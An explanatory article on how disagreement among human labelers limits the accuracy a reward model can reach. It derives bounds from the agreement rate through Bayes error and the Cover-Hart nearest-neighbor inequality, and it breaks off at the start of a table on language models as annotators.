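# How Agreement Between Human Labelers Limits the Measured Accuracy of a Reward Model

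## What do an agreement rate and a reward model's accuracy measure?

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores an AI system's response to estimate how much a person would like it. Given two responses to the same prompt, it predicts that a person will prefer the one with the higher score. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its output instead of a hand-written formula for success. Training produces far more responses than people could read, so developers collect judgments on a sample, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores for the rest.

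People often disagree about which response is better. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that two labelers picked the same response about 73 percent of the time. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 legal preference pairs, agreement is around 80 percent. This disagreement limits the test score any reward model can get, because a single prediction can't match two people who gave opposite answers.

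### From a person's choice to a test score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer on top. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number.

The training data consist of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, A and B, from which a labeler picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. Other developers show two responses and ask for an answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that a scale with an even number of steps rules out ties, and that developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain A or B before training.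 This reduction discards how strongly each labeler preferred a response and keeps only how many labelers chose each one.

A reward model could memorize its training labels, so developers test it on pairs they kept out of training. For example, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gathered expert preferences between long research reports on more than 5,000 queries for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They split the queries 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so that no query appeared in more than one set. Accuracy is the fraction of test pairs on which the reward model scores the labeled winner higher, and random guessing would average 50 percent.

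### One pair, worked by hand

Take a large population of people and draw each label from one of them at random. This population is the labeler pool. For any one pair, the majority share m is the fraction of the pool that picks the more popular response, and it lies between 1/2 and 1. The margin d is the majority's share minus the minority's:

d = m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everybody agrees.

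Suppose 70 percent of the pool prefers A and 30 percent prefers B, so m = 0.7 and d = 0.4. Two labelers drawn independently both pick A with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both pick B with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so they agree with probability 0.58. A model that always picks the favorite, A, matches a single randomly drawn labeler with probability 0.70. A model that always picks B matches with probability 0.30.

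The same arithmetic for other splits gives:

| Majority share m | Margin d | Two labelers agree | Naming the favorite matches one labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A general formula for the third column follows from writing the two shares in terms of the margin, m = (1 + d)/2 and 1 − m = (1 − d)/2:

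m² + (1 − m)² = [(1 + d)² + (1 − d)²]/4 = (1 + d²)/2

A dataset holds many pairs with different margins. The agreement rate p is the chance that two labelers drawn independently pick the same response, averaged over pairs. With E[·] for the average over pairs,

p = (1 + E[d²])/2

Rearranging this formula gives E[d²] = 2p − 1, so the 72.6 percent agreement among the InstructGPT training labelers corresponds to an average squared margin of 0.452. The formula holds regardless of why people prefer one response to another.

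In practice, researchers estimate p by having two or more people label the same pairs and counting the matches, often on a small sample. *LegalRewardBench* bases its figure on a double-blind check of 5 percent of its pairs, or about 67. With a sample of that size, an agreement rate of 80 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### Kappa

Many papers report Cohen's kappa beside the agreement rate, or instead of it. Two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this:

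κ = (p − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. If both labelers choose the first response half the time and the second half the time, then pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and

κ = (p − 0.5)/0.5 = 2p − 1

For balanced two-way choices, kappa equals the average squared margin, E[d²]. Preference data tend to be balanced if the collector shuffles which response comes first. With balanced answers, an agreement rate of 72.6 percent would mean a kappa of 0.452.

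The shortcut kappa = 2p − 1 fails when annotators choose one answer much more often than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should act on a user's remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5 percent of the time. Chance agreement at those rates is also 99.5 percent, so kappa is 0, while the shortcut gives 0.99.

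Medical researchers sometimes report both ordinary kappa and an adjusted version, which is twice the observed agreement minus one. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compares two kinds of hospital record on 32 conditions, most of them uncommon. Ordinary kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.83 across the conditions, while adjusted kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. Recovering p from a published kappa requires knowing which version it is and how balanced the answers were.

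### The Bradley-Terry model

So far each pair has had its own majority share, with no link between one pair and another. Most reward models add a link. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the prevalent way to learn scores from pairwise comparisons. It assumes that each response has a score r and that

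P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, r_A − r_B. A gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of about 0.85, the natural logarithm of the odds 0.7/0.3, gives 70/30. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction because it leaves the gaps unchanged.

Training adjusts the model's scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each labeled pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the labeler picked. If 70 percent of labelers pick A, the average loss on that pair is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), where q is the model's probability for A. This loss is smallest at q = 0.7, so training pushes the model to match the split among labelers, even though each training label records only A or B.

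The Bradley-Terry model restricts how the preference splits for different pairs can relate to each other. If people prefer A to B by 70/30 and B to C by 70/30, the reward gaps add up, so the model predicts a split of about 84/16 between A and C. Actual labelers may split differently, but the formula for p holds either way.

### Three things to test against

"Accuracy" is ambiguous until one says what the model has to match, and researchers use three different targets.

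The simplest way to measure a reward model's accuracy is to compare its choice on each pair of responses with one person's label. *DualEval* (2026), which presents a method for ranking language models, checks two reward models against votes from an arena, a service where users compare two responses and vote for one. With ties excluded, the better reward model picked the response the user voted for in 73.9 percent of 195 coding pairs and 87.5 percent of 120 math pairs. This reward model could be better at judging math, or voters could agree more about math. The accuracies alone don't show which explanation is right.

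The second target is the majority vote. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on prompts that combine images and text, collects three judgments per example. For its preference comparisons, it drops cases where the annotators gave three different answers or the majority called a tie. Voting makes the label more stable, but if 70% of people prefer one response, a majority of three will still sometimes choose the other. Dropping the contested cases also changes the test, because people probably agree more than usual on the pairs that remain.

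The third target is the split itself, expressed as a probability. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, ask language models what proportion of annotators would give a certain label and measure how far the answers are, on average, from the true proportion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar target for numerical ratings and compares the spread of a model's predicted rewards with the spread of repeated human ratings. This target can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. On the 70/30 pair, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 and one that gives it 0.99 both choose A, so their accuracy is the same, but the first matches the pool's split exactly and the second is off by 0.29.

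A model that predicts one target well may not predict another well. Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer predicted the majority label better than the proportion of labelers who chose each label.

### Assumptions

The results derived from these definitions depend on four assumptions. Ni and colleagues use much the same model, in which their annotators represent a wider population and each label is a coin toss whose bias depends on the item.

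- The pool is large. In a small one, drawing the first labeler noticeably changes who is left. If 28 of 40 people prefer A, two different people from the group agree with probability 0.569, a little under the 0.58 for an unlimited pool with the same split. With 7 out of 10 it falls to 0.533.
- Labels are independent given the pair. Once the split is known, one person's answer carries no further information about another's. Labelers who confer break this assumption. So can fatigue or drifting standards, if they affect several labelers in the same way; Lambert points out that preferences may shift as a person labels many examples in a row, while the usual methods treat the labels as independent. Correlation between different pairs is a milder problem. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from one ranking task were strongly correlated, which makes a test set less informative than its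 size suggests but leaves the expected accuracy where it was.
- Test labels come from the same pool as the labels used to measure agreement, and the model's training labels do too. The InstructGPT data show what happens otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the group left out and 72.4 percent on the labelers who had supplied the training data. A second set of labelers, hired separately and without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, against 72.6 percent for the first set. So p belongs to a particular group of people as well as to a particular set of pairs.
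- The model does not know who labeled the pair. It sees the prompt and the two responses, and it gives one answer whoever the labeler turns out to be. A model that knew the labeler's tastes could predict that person's departures from the majority.

### The common claim

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) argues against a common belief among researchers that p is a cap on accuracy. On that view, if people agree with each other only 73 percent of the time, no model can agree with them more often than that. Richie and colleagues found the belief in medical and computational journals, university lectures and slides by a standard textbook's authors. Some writers may mean only that low agreement predicts low accuracy, but Richie and colleagues think most intend a strict bound. The belief has cost money. By their account,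 Hill and colleagues collected a new dataset of word similarities in 2015 partly because models had already reached the agreement rate on the old ones, which therefore seemed to leave no room for improvement.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed p, the rate at which two people agree. On the 70/30 pair, two people agree 58 percent of the time, but a model that always picks the favorite agrees with them 70 percent of the time. The InstructGPT reward model's 72.4 percent accuracy in 2022 was close to the 72.6 percent agreement rate, but that doesn't show it had almost nothing left to gain. It remains to establish what does cap accuracy and whether that cap can be calculated from p.

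## How accurate can a model be on one person's label?

The most accurate model possible picks the more popular response on every pair. It still misses whenever the labeler belongs to the minority, so the best achievable score depends on how lopsided people's preferences are. The single-label ceiling is the highest expected accuracy against one held-out person's label. In terms of the margin d, it equals

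(1 + E[d])/2

The agreement rate p gives only a range for the highest accuracy a model can reach on one person's label. If two labelers agree 73 percent of the time, this ceiling is between 73 and 83.9 percent.

### The best guess on each pair

Always picking the favorite matches a randomly drawn labeler with probability m, and always picking the other response does no better. Mixing the two answers doesn't help either. A model that picks the favorite with probability q matches the labeler with probability

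qm + (1 − q)(1 − m) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)d/2

and unless the pair is an even split, this keeps rising until q = 1.

By the same reasoning, the best predictor scores m = (1 + d)/2 on every pair, and the average of m over all pairs is the ceiling. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi prove the result for two-way classification in general in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*. The Bayes classifier is the rule that always picks the more likely class, and the Bayes error is its error rate. For preference pairs, the Bayes error is (1 − E[d])/2, which is the average minority share.

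A reward model may be unable to follow this rule for every pair, because it gives each response a single score. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three majorities. The ceiling is still a valid upper limit then, but the reward model can't reach it.

If a model picks the less popular response on a pair, its chance of a match falls from m to 1 − m, a drop of d. The drop is 2 percentage points on a 51/49 pair and 80 on a 90/10 pair. A model can therefore get close to the ceiling while misjudging many of the pairs on which people are nearly evenly divided. For example, if it picks the less popular response on a tenth of all pairs, and those pairs all split 60/40, its accuracy is only 2 points below the ceiling.

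### The range that p allows

The agreement rate, p = (1 + E[d²])/2, depends on the average squared margin, while the ceiling depends on the average margin. Two inequalities relate the agreement rate to the ceiling.

For the lower bound, note that d lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it can't make it larger. Since d² ≤ d on every pair, E[d²] ≤ E[d], and so

p = (1 + E[d²])/2 ≤ (1 + E[d])/2

For the upper bound, use the fact that a variance is never negative. The variance of the margin across pairs is E[d²] − (E[d])², so (E[d])² ≤ E[d²] = 2p − 1. Taking square roots gives E[d] ≤ √(2p − 1). Together,

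p ≤ single-label ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2p − 1))/2

Two invented datasets show how the ceiling can land at either end when p = 0.73:

- **Every pair splits about 84/16.** Two labelers agree with probability 0.839² + 0.161² ≈ 0.73. A model that always picks the favorite is right 83.9 percent of the time, the top of the range. The upper bound becomes an equality only if every pair has the same margin.
- **Even splits and unanimous pairs.** People divide evenly on 54 percent of pairs and all agree on the other 46 percent. Two labelers agree with probability 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.73. The best model also gets half of the even splits and all of the unanimous pairs, so its accuracy is 73 percent. The lower bound becomes an equality only if d² = d on every pair, which means that every margin is 0 or 1.

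The ceiling can also take values in between. If 72 percent of pairs split 90/10 and the other 28 percent split evenly, p is still 0.73 and the ceiling is about 78.8 percent. More generally, suppose a fraction w of pairs have margin s and the rest split evenly. Keeping p at 0.73 requires ws² = 0.46, so E[d] = ws = 0.46/s. As s rises from 0.678 to 1, the ceiling falls continuously from 83.9 to 73 percent. The same construction works for any p between 0.5 and 1, so no formula that uses only p can give a narrower range.

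What p leaves out is how much the margin varies from pair to pair. Writing Var(d) for that variance, the exact relation is

single-label ceiling = (1 + √(2p − 1 − Var(d)))/2

At a fixed agreement rate p, the ceiling on accuracy is lower when agreement varies more from pair to pair. The model gains accuracy on unanimous pairs, but keeping p fixed means that other pairs must be more divided, and the model loses more accuracy on those than it gains.

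| Agreement rate p | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling | Width of range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% | 12.4 |
| 65% | 65% | 77.4% | 12.4 |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% | 11.6 |
| 73% | 73% | 83.9% | 10.9 |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% | 8.7 |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The InstructGPT training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which puts the highest accuracy a model could reach on one person's label between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. Real datasets probably fall between the two ends of their range, because some pairs contain an obvious error and others come down to taste. Narrowing the range requires either more labels per pair or an assumption about how margins vary, such as the one in the Bradley-Terry model.

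### A ceiling calculated from the top of the range

It is easy to assume equal noise on every item without noticing what the assumption does to the answer. *TripScore* (2025), which develops a reward for training language models to plan trips, starts from a pairwise agreement of 71.69 percent among human annotators and calculates a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9 percent. The calculation allows three possible labels. It assumes that an annotator gives the true label with the same probability r on every item and otherwise picks one of the two wrong labels at random. Two annotators then agree with probability

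r² + (1 − r)²/2

Setting this equal to 0.7169 gives r ≈ 0.839. (With two labels, an agreement rate of 73 percent happens to produce the same figure.)

For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest when every item is equally noisy. *TripScore* checks this assumption. If r is 0.839, three annotators should all agree about 59 percent of the time, and the observed rate was 59.0 percent. But a dataset with very uneven noise could pass the same check. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 48 percent of items, split evenly between two labels on 39 percent, and split evenly among all three on 13 percent. Two annotators would still agree about 72 percent of the time, and three about 59 percent, but the best possible model would match only about 72 percent of labels. So 83.9 percent is better read as an upper limit on the ceiling than as an estimate of it.

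### The gap is at most 12.5 points

On a single pair, the best model's chance of matching a labeler exceeds the chance that two labelers agree by

(1 + d)/2 − (1 + d²)/2 = d(1 − d)/2

This is zero for an even split, where everyone is guessing, and for a unanimous pair, where everyone is right. It peaks at 1/8 when d = 1/2, halfway between the two, so the average over a dataset can't exceed 12.5 percentage points.

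A dataset reaches that maximum only if every pair splits 75/25. Two labelers then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the ceiling is 75 percent. The largest possible gap is smaller at any other agreement rate. At p = 0.90 it is 4.7 points, because labelers disagree too rarely for a better predictor to gain much.

### Why 100 percent is out of reach

The upper bound equals 1 only if √(2p − 1) = 1, which requires p = 1. Any disagreement between labelers puts the bound below 100 percent, because even the best model must mispredict the labels of people who dissent.

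Solving the formula for the agreement rate p shows that a ceiling of c requires p to be at least c² + (1 − c)². A 90 percent ceiling requires agreement of at least 82 percent, a 95 percent ceiling requires 90.5 percent, and a 99 percent ceiling requires 98 percent. These are minimums because they assume the most favorable case, in which every pair has the same margin.

More training can't remove the error because it can't supply the missing information. Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which a student passes a course if three quantities add up to less than 7: hours of television, beers per day, and a third factor that covers things like laziness and learning difficulties. Someone who knew all three could predict every result. But nobody can observe the third factor, and the best possible predictor using only television and beer is wrong about 2.0 percent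 of the time. The error rate rises to 2.2 percent with television alone and 3.0 percent with no information.

In the example's probability model, a student whose television and beer add up to 6 has about a 63 percent chance of passing, and the third factor determines whether they do. Records of a million more students would let a statistician estimate that chance more precisely, but wouldn't reveal which of two students with identical records will fail.

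With preference data, the unobserved factor is the labeler, so the model predicts the same preference for everyone. If 70 percent of labelers prefer one response in a pair, training on a billion more labels could make the model more certain which response is the favorite, but its prediction would still be wrong for the 30 percent who prefer the other.

More data and larger models can close the gap between a model's accuracy and the ceiling. Devroye and colleagues show that a classifier's error exceeds the Bayes error by at most twice the average error in its estimated probabilities. If a reward model's predicted splits are off by 3 percentage points on average, and it always picks the response it predicts more labelers will prefer, its accuracy is at most 6 points below the ceiling. With enough data, some learning methods get arbitrarily close to the Bayes error for any distribution, but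 no rate of convergence is guaranteed for every distribution.

A plateau in test accuracy doesn't show that a model has reached the ceiling. The model may be too simple to represent people's preferences, in which case a larger one could do better on the same data. Statistical methods also can't reliably determine the ceiling from ordinary training data. Devroye and colleagues note that any method of estimating the Bayes error from a finite set of labeled examples will be arbitrarily poor on some distribution.

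How much error is unavoidable also depends on the task. In *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) contrast handwritten digits, on which one model had a test error of just 0.21 percent, with medical images, on which even trained technologists can disagree about the label. They also warn that a test error below the Bayes error may mean researchers have overfitted to the test set, for instance by repeatedly choosing the model that does best on it.

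A model can also score above the ceiling by luck on a small test, because the ceiling limits only expected accuracy. If every pair splits 84/16, the best possible model has about a 17 percent chance of a perfect score on 10 pairs. On 100 pairs, the chance is about 1 in 40 million.

### The nearest-neighbor theorem

The algebra behind the two-sided bound is more than half a century older than reward models. In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, Cover and Hart (1967) studied one of the simplest classification methods, which finds the most similar labeled example and copies its label. They asked how this method compares with the best possible classifier when the collection of labeled examples is very large.

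Take a two-way choice in which the less likely class has probability a. As the collection grows, the nearest example gets closer and closer to the new case, until its label behaves like a second, independent draw from the same probabilities. The method makes an error when the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2a(1 − a). Averaging over cases gives the nearest-neighbor error:

L_NN = 2E[a(1 − a)]

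The Bayes error is L* = E[a], since the best classifier is wrong exactly when the less likely class turns up. Because a is at most one half, 2(1 − a) is at least 1, and L_NN can't be smaller than L*. In the other direction,

L_NN = 2(E[a] − E[a²]) ≤ 2(E[a] − (E[a])²) = 2L*(1 − L*)

The inequality in the middle again uses the fact that a variance can't be negative. Cover and Hart's result is therefore

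L* ≤ L_NN ≤ 2L*(1 − L*)

For preference pairs, let a be the minority share, 1 − m. Then L_NN is the probability that two labelers disagree, 1 − p, and L* is 1 minus the single-label ceiling. The left-hand inequality gives the lower bound on the ceiling. The right-hand inequality rearranges to (1 − 2L*)² ≤ 1 − 2L_NN = 2p − 1, and taking square roots gives the upper bound.

Cover and Hart had to show that a neighbor's label acts like a second draw for the same case, and their proof relied on conditions such as continuity. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two short proofs that work for all distributions, one of them due to Charles Stone. Preference data doesn't need this step when two people label the same pair, because the second person's label is the second draw. The bound then applies without any assumption about similar pairs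 or an unlimited dataset.

People often drop the factor 1 − L* and remember the theorem as a looser bound, that the nearest-neighbor error is at most twice the Bayes error. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarized it as half the classification information in an infinite sample being in the nearest neighbor. For preference pairs, the looser bound means that the best model's error is at least half the rate at which people disagree. With p = 0.73, people disagree 27 percent of the time, so the best model's error is at least 13.5 percent and its accuracy is at most 86.5 percent. The full formula lowers that ceiling to 83.9 percent.

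The factor of two is nearly exact when errors are rare and too high when they are common. *Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* (2024), a set of online notes, gives an example of each. If the best classifier is wrong 0.001 percent of the time, the nearest-neighbor method is wrong at most 0.002 percent of the time. If the best classifier is wrong 25 percent of the time, doubling gives a limit of 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, but for two-way choices the full inequality lowers the limit to 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent. The nearest-neighbor method is then right at least 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the best classifier, and these are the two figures that produced the 12.5-point gap.

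### Alice and Bob

Gneiting (2018), in *On the Cover-Hart Inequality*, presents the theorem as a prediction game. Bob predicts a future observation after seeing one previous observation, while Alice can see as many as she likes before predicting. For a large class of error measures, Alice can at best halve Bob's error.

In a preference dataset, one labeler's choice can be used to predict another's. This prediction is wrong whenever the two disagree, which happens with probability 1 − p. An ideal reward model instead predicts the response that most of the labeler pool prefers on each pair. Its error rate on one person's label is still at least half the disagreement rate. If two labelers disagree 27 percent of the time, the model is wrong at least 13.5 percent of the time, however much data it is trained on.

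There is a simple way to see why Alice can't do better than that. Give each test pair to two labelers and compare one answer from Alice with both of their labels. When the labelers agree, she can match both. When they disagree, any answer she gives matches one and misses the other. Her average accuracy is therefore at most

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

This argument holds even if the labelers influenced each other, and even if Alice has memorized the test set, as long as she gives one answer per pair and p comes from the same labels. The tighter bound, (1 + √(2p − 1))/2, requires independent labels. It is lower because two labelers sometimes both choose the less popular response, and then Alice matches neither. On an 84/16 pair this happens about 2.6 percent of the time, which accounts for the difference between the two bounds, 86.5 and 83.9 percent.

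Gneiting suggests that the factor of two may help explain why competing forecasters often get similar scores. If one forecaster's error is more than double another's, they may be working from different information. Similarly, if a reward model's error is less than half the disagreement rate, the model might have some information about who labeled each pair, or the researchers might have measured disagreement on harder pairs than those in the test set.

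Gneiting also considers predictions in the form of probabilities, for which p determines the best possible score exactly instead of giving a range. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of an outcome and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If Bob is certain that the next person will share his preference, he scores 0 when he is right and 1 when he is wrong, for an average of 1 − p. Alice predicts the true split, m, and her expected score on each pair is m(1 − m), half of Bob's 2m(1 − m). The best possible average Brier score is therefore (1 − p)/2. With p = 0.73, it is 0.135 both for the dataset in which every pair splits 84/16 and for the mixture of even splits and unanimous pairs, even though their accuracy ceilings differ by almost 11 points.

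## How can a model agree with people more than they agree with each other?

A labeler who departs from the majority usually disagrees with other people. A model that has learned what most people prefer can pick the popular response every time, so it disagrees only with labelers who depart from the majority. To agree with people more often than they agree with each other, a model has to pick the popular response more reliably than a single labeler does. Some models do this, most easily on tasks where people agree little, and others do not.

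### One label against many

On a 70/30 pair, copying one person's label predicts a second person's choice 58 percent of the time. Asking several people and copying their majority works better:

| Labels consulted | Majority names the favorite | Prediction matches a new labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 66.0% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 69.3% |
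| Unlimited | 100% | 70.0% |

A reward model often gets only one label per training pair, but it can combine evidence from different pairs. If most people prefer direct answers, this preference will show up across thousands of pairs, and individual labelers' differences from it will mostly cancel out. The model then applies what it learned to unlabeled pairs.

Reading the table backwards converts a model's accuracy into a number of people. A model that matches new labelers 63.5 percent of the time on such pairs does as well as a panel of five. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, call this number the model's rater equivalence. In one of their examples it is 1.96, which means the model does as well as a panel with two people on 96 percent of items and one person on the rest. They warn that a poor method of combining the panel's labels makes the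 model look better than it is.

### The condition for beating the agreement rate

Suppose every pair has the same majority share m, and a model finds the favorite with probability c. From the earlier formula for a model that sometimes picks the less popular response, its accuracy is (1 + (2c − 1)d)/2, while p is (1 + d²)/2. Unless the pairs are even splits, the model's accuracy is higher than p exactly when 2c − 1 > d. Since d = 2m − 1, this means

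c > m

To agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other, a model has to pick the favorite more often than one labeler does, which is with probability m. If p is 73 percent and every pair splits 84/16, a model that picks the favorite on 80 percent of pairs is 70.3 percent accurate, which is below p. A model that picks it on 90 percent of pairs is 77.1 percent accurate, which is above p. By the same formula, the InstructGPT reward model's 72.4 percent accuracy would mean it picked the favorite on 83.3 percent of pairs, compared with 83.6 percent for one labeler.

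The condition is harder to meet when people agree more. With equal margins, the model must find the favorite on more than 72 percent of pairs if people agree 60 percent of the time, and on almost 95 percent if they agree 90 percent of the time.

Real pairs have different margins. If c is the model's chance of finding the favorite on pairs with a given margin, subtracting p from the accuracy and averaging over pairs gives

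accuracy − p = E[d(c − m)]

The margin d acts as a weight, so lopsided pairs count most. Suppose half the pairs split 90/10 and half split 60/40, and a model finds the favorite on 95 percent of the lopsided pairs but guesses on the close ones. Its accuracy is 68 percent, above the agreement rate p of 67 percent, even though it finds the favorite on only 72.5 percent of all pairs, while one labeler finds it on 75 percent.

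Current models may show a similar pattern. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are, found that the scores of reward models and other AI judges tracked average human ratings less closely on examples where the annotators disagreed.

No model can beat p if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, because the ceiling on accuracy then equals p.

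### Older systems and simulations

According to Richie and colleagues, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for evidence for the common claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a system can perform. Neither they nor a professional literature search service found any, but they did find 20 systems in 6 papers that had outperformed human agreement, on tasks ranging from recognizing entities in clinical notes to detecting deception. These cases refute a strict limit, but they don't show how often models exceed human agreement.

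Comparing a model's agreement with people to their agreement with each other requires the same measure for both. Researchers often report human agreement as kappa and a model's performance as F1, which combines the fraction of the model's positive labels that are correct with the fraction of all positive items that it finds. The two measures are nearly equal when annotators search long texts for rare phrases, because chance agreement is then close to zero. But on balanced two-way choices, two people who agree 73 percent of the time have an F1 of 0.73 and a kappa of 0.46. A model with an F1 of 0.6 would seem to beat that kappa, even though it matches people less often than they match each other.

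Richie and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating both the annotators and the model and scoring them the same way. In their first experiment, each item is a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an annotator labels it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Two simulated annotators each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and both labeled all 100 test items. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model with the same form as the annotators' labeling rule, learned from the combined training labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 was 0.67 against the annotators, and the annotators' average F1 was 0.58 against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the annotators.

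These numbers fit the theory closely. For balanced two-way labels, the expected kappa between annotators is E[d²], and the highest expected kappa between a model and an annotator is E[d]. In this simulation E[d²] is about 0.17, near the observed 0.16. That figure alone implies that a model's kappa can't exceed √0.17, or about 0.42. But the simulation specifies every margin, and averaging them gives an exact ceiling of about 0.35. The model had therefore learned practically everything there was to learn, so its lead over the annotators was about as large as it could be.

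Human agreement still helped predict the model's performance. Across the runs, the F1 between annotators correlated at 0.48 with the model's F1. When an annotator happens to pick the favorite more often, they match both the model and the other annotator more often. Richie and colleagues suggest that this correlation may be part of why people believe in a strict limit.

### When the model loses

The second experiment made the task more realistic. Annotators could have different thresholds for a positive label, be more consistent than before, and use a second variable that was not available to the model. Some models always output the more likely label, while others sampled a label from their predicted probabilities. Richie and colleagues ran 400 simulations for each of 54 combinations of these settings. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 combinations and lower in 8.

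Seven of the eight losses involved models that chose at random. Five of those seven occurred with the noisiest annotators, where choosing at random makes the model about as noisy as a person. The model also lacks a variable that people use, so it agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

A model that always gave its more likely label agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other in only one case. In that case the annotators were at their most consistent, shared a threshold, and gave the hidden variable half the weight of the visible one. The calculated probabilities show that each annotator gives the label an item is more likely to receive on about 92 percent of items, while a model that sees only the visible variable does so on about 85 percent. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in a milder and perhaps more typical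 case, where they had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the hidden variable had a quarter of the visible one's weight.

Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the model's lead. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, they disagree on the items between their thresholds. The model learns a threshold about halfway between theirs and matches one of them on each of those items. If both annotators were perfectly consistent, its accuracy could reach the looser limit of (1 + p)/2. The tighter limit doesn't apply because two fixed annotators with opposite leanings aren't independent draws from one pool.

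Real models can also score lower than people because of how researchers set up the task. In *NepPlural* (2026), three language models and several native speakers labeled Nepali comments about migration with personas such as "Pro-Migration". A held-out native speaker had an average F1 of 0.75 against the other annotators' labels. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.86 when they could abstain, but between 0.49 and 0.51 when they had to choose a persona for every comment. Even when forced to choose, they scored at least 0.83 on comments to which people had given a persona. Their overall scores were low because they also assigned personas to comments that people thought had none.

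### An early case from RLHF

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the first large studies of RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on crowdworkers' choices between two responses. They then compared the model's choices, the crowdworkers' choices and their own on about 320 test examples. The model agreed most with the crowdworkers, as one would expect from its training. But while the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than that.

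This comparison involves two labeler pools, so 63 percent isn't p for either. Suppose both researchers and crowdworkers split 70/30 in favor of A. A researcher and a crowdworker then agree 58 percent of the time, while a model that has learned the crowdworkers' favorite matches a researcher 70 percent of the time. If the researchers instead split 40/60 and the crowdworkers still split 70/30, researchers agree with crowdworkers 46 percent of the time and with the model only 40 percent. The model's advantage suggests that the two groups often had the same favorite, and that the model filtered out some of the noise in the crowdworkers' labels. It doesn't show that the model agreed with researchers more than researchers agreed with each other.

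The evidence is also weak, because the model's lead was slight and an agreement rate near 63 percent on 320 examples has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor, because the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

The gap was larger on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had built to test for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model chose the intended answer 86 percent of the time, while another research team had reported an average human score of 75 percent. Here too, the people taking the test and the people who wrote it may have had different standards.

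### Language models as annotators

Researchers now often ask a general-purpose language model to label data or judge responses instead of training a reward model on one pool's labels. The same condition applies to these models, and there is much more recent evidence about them.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Three people and 13 language models labeled the same 100 texts per task, using the same written instructions. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The results below leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse:

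| Tasks | Alpha between people | Alpha between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
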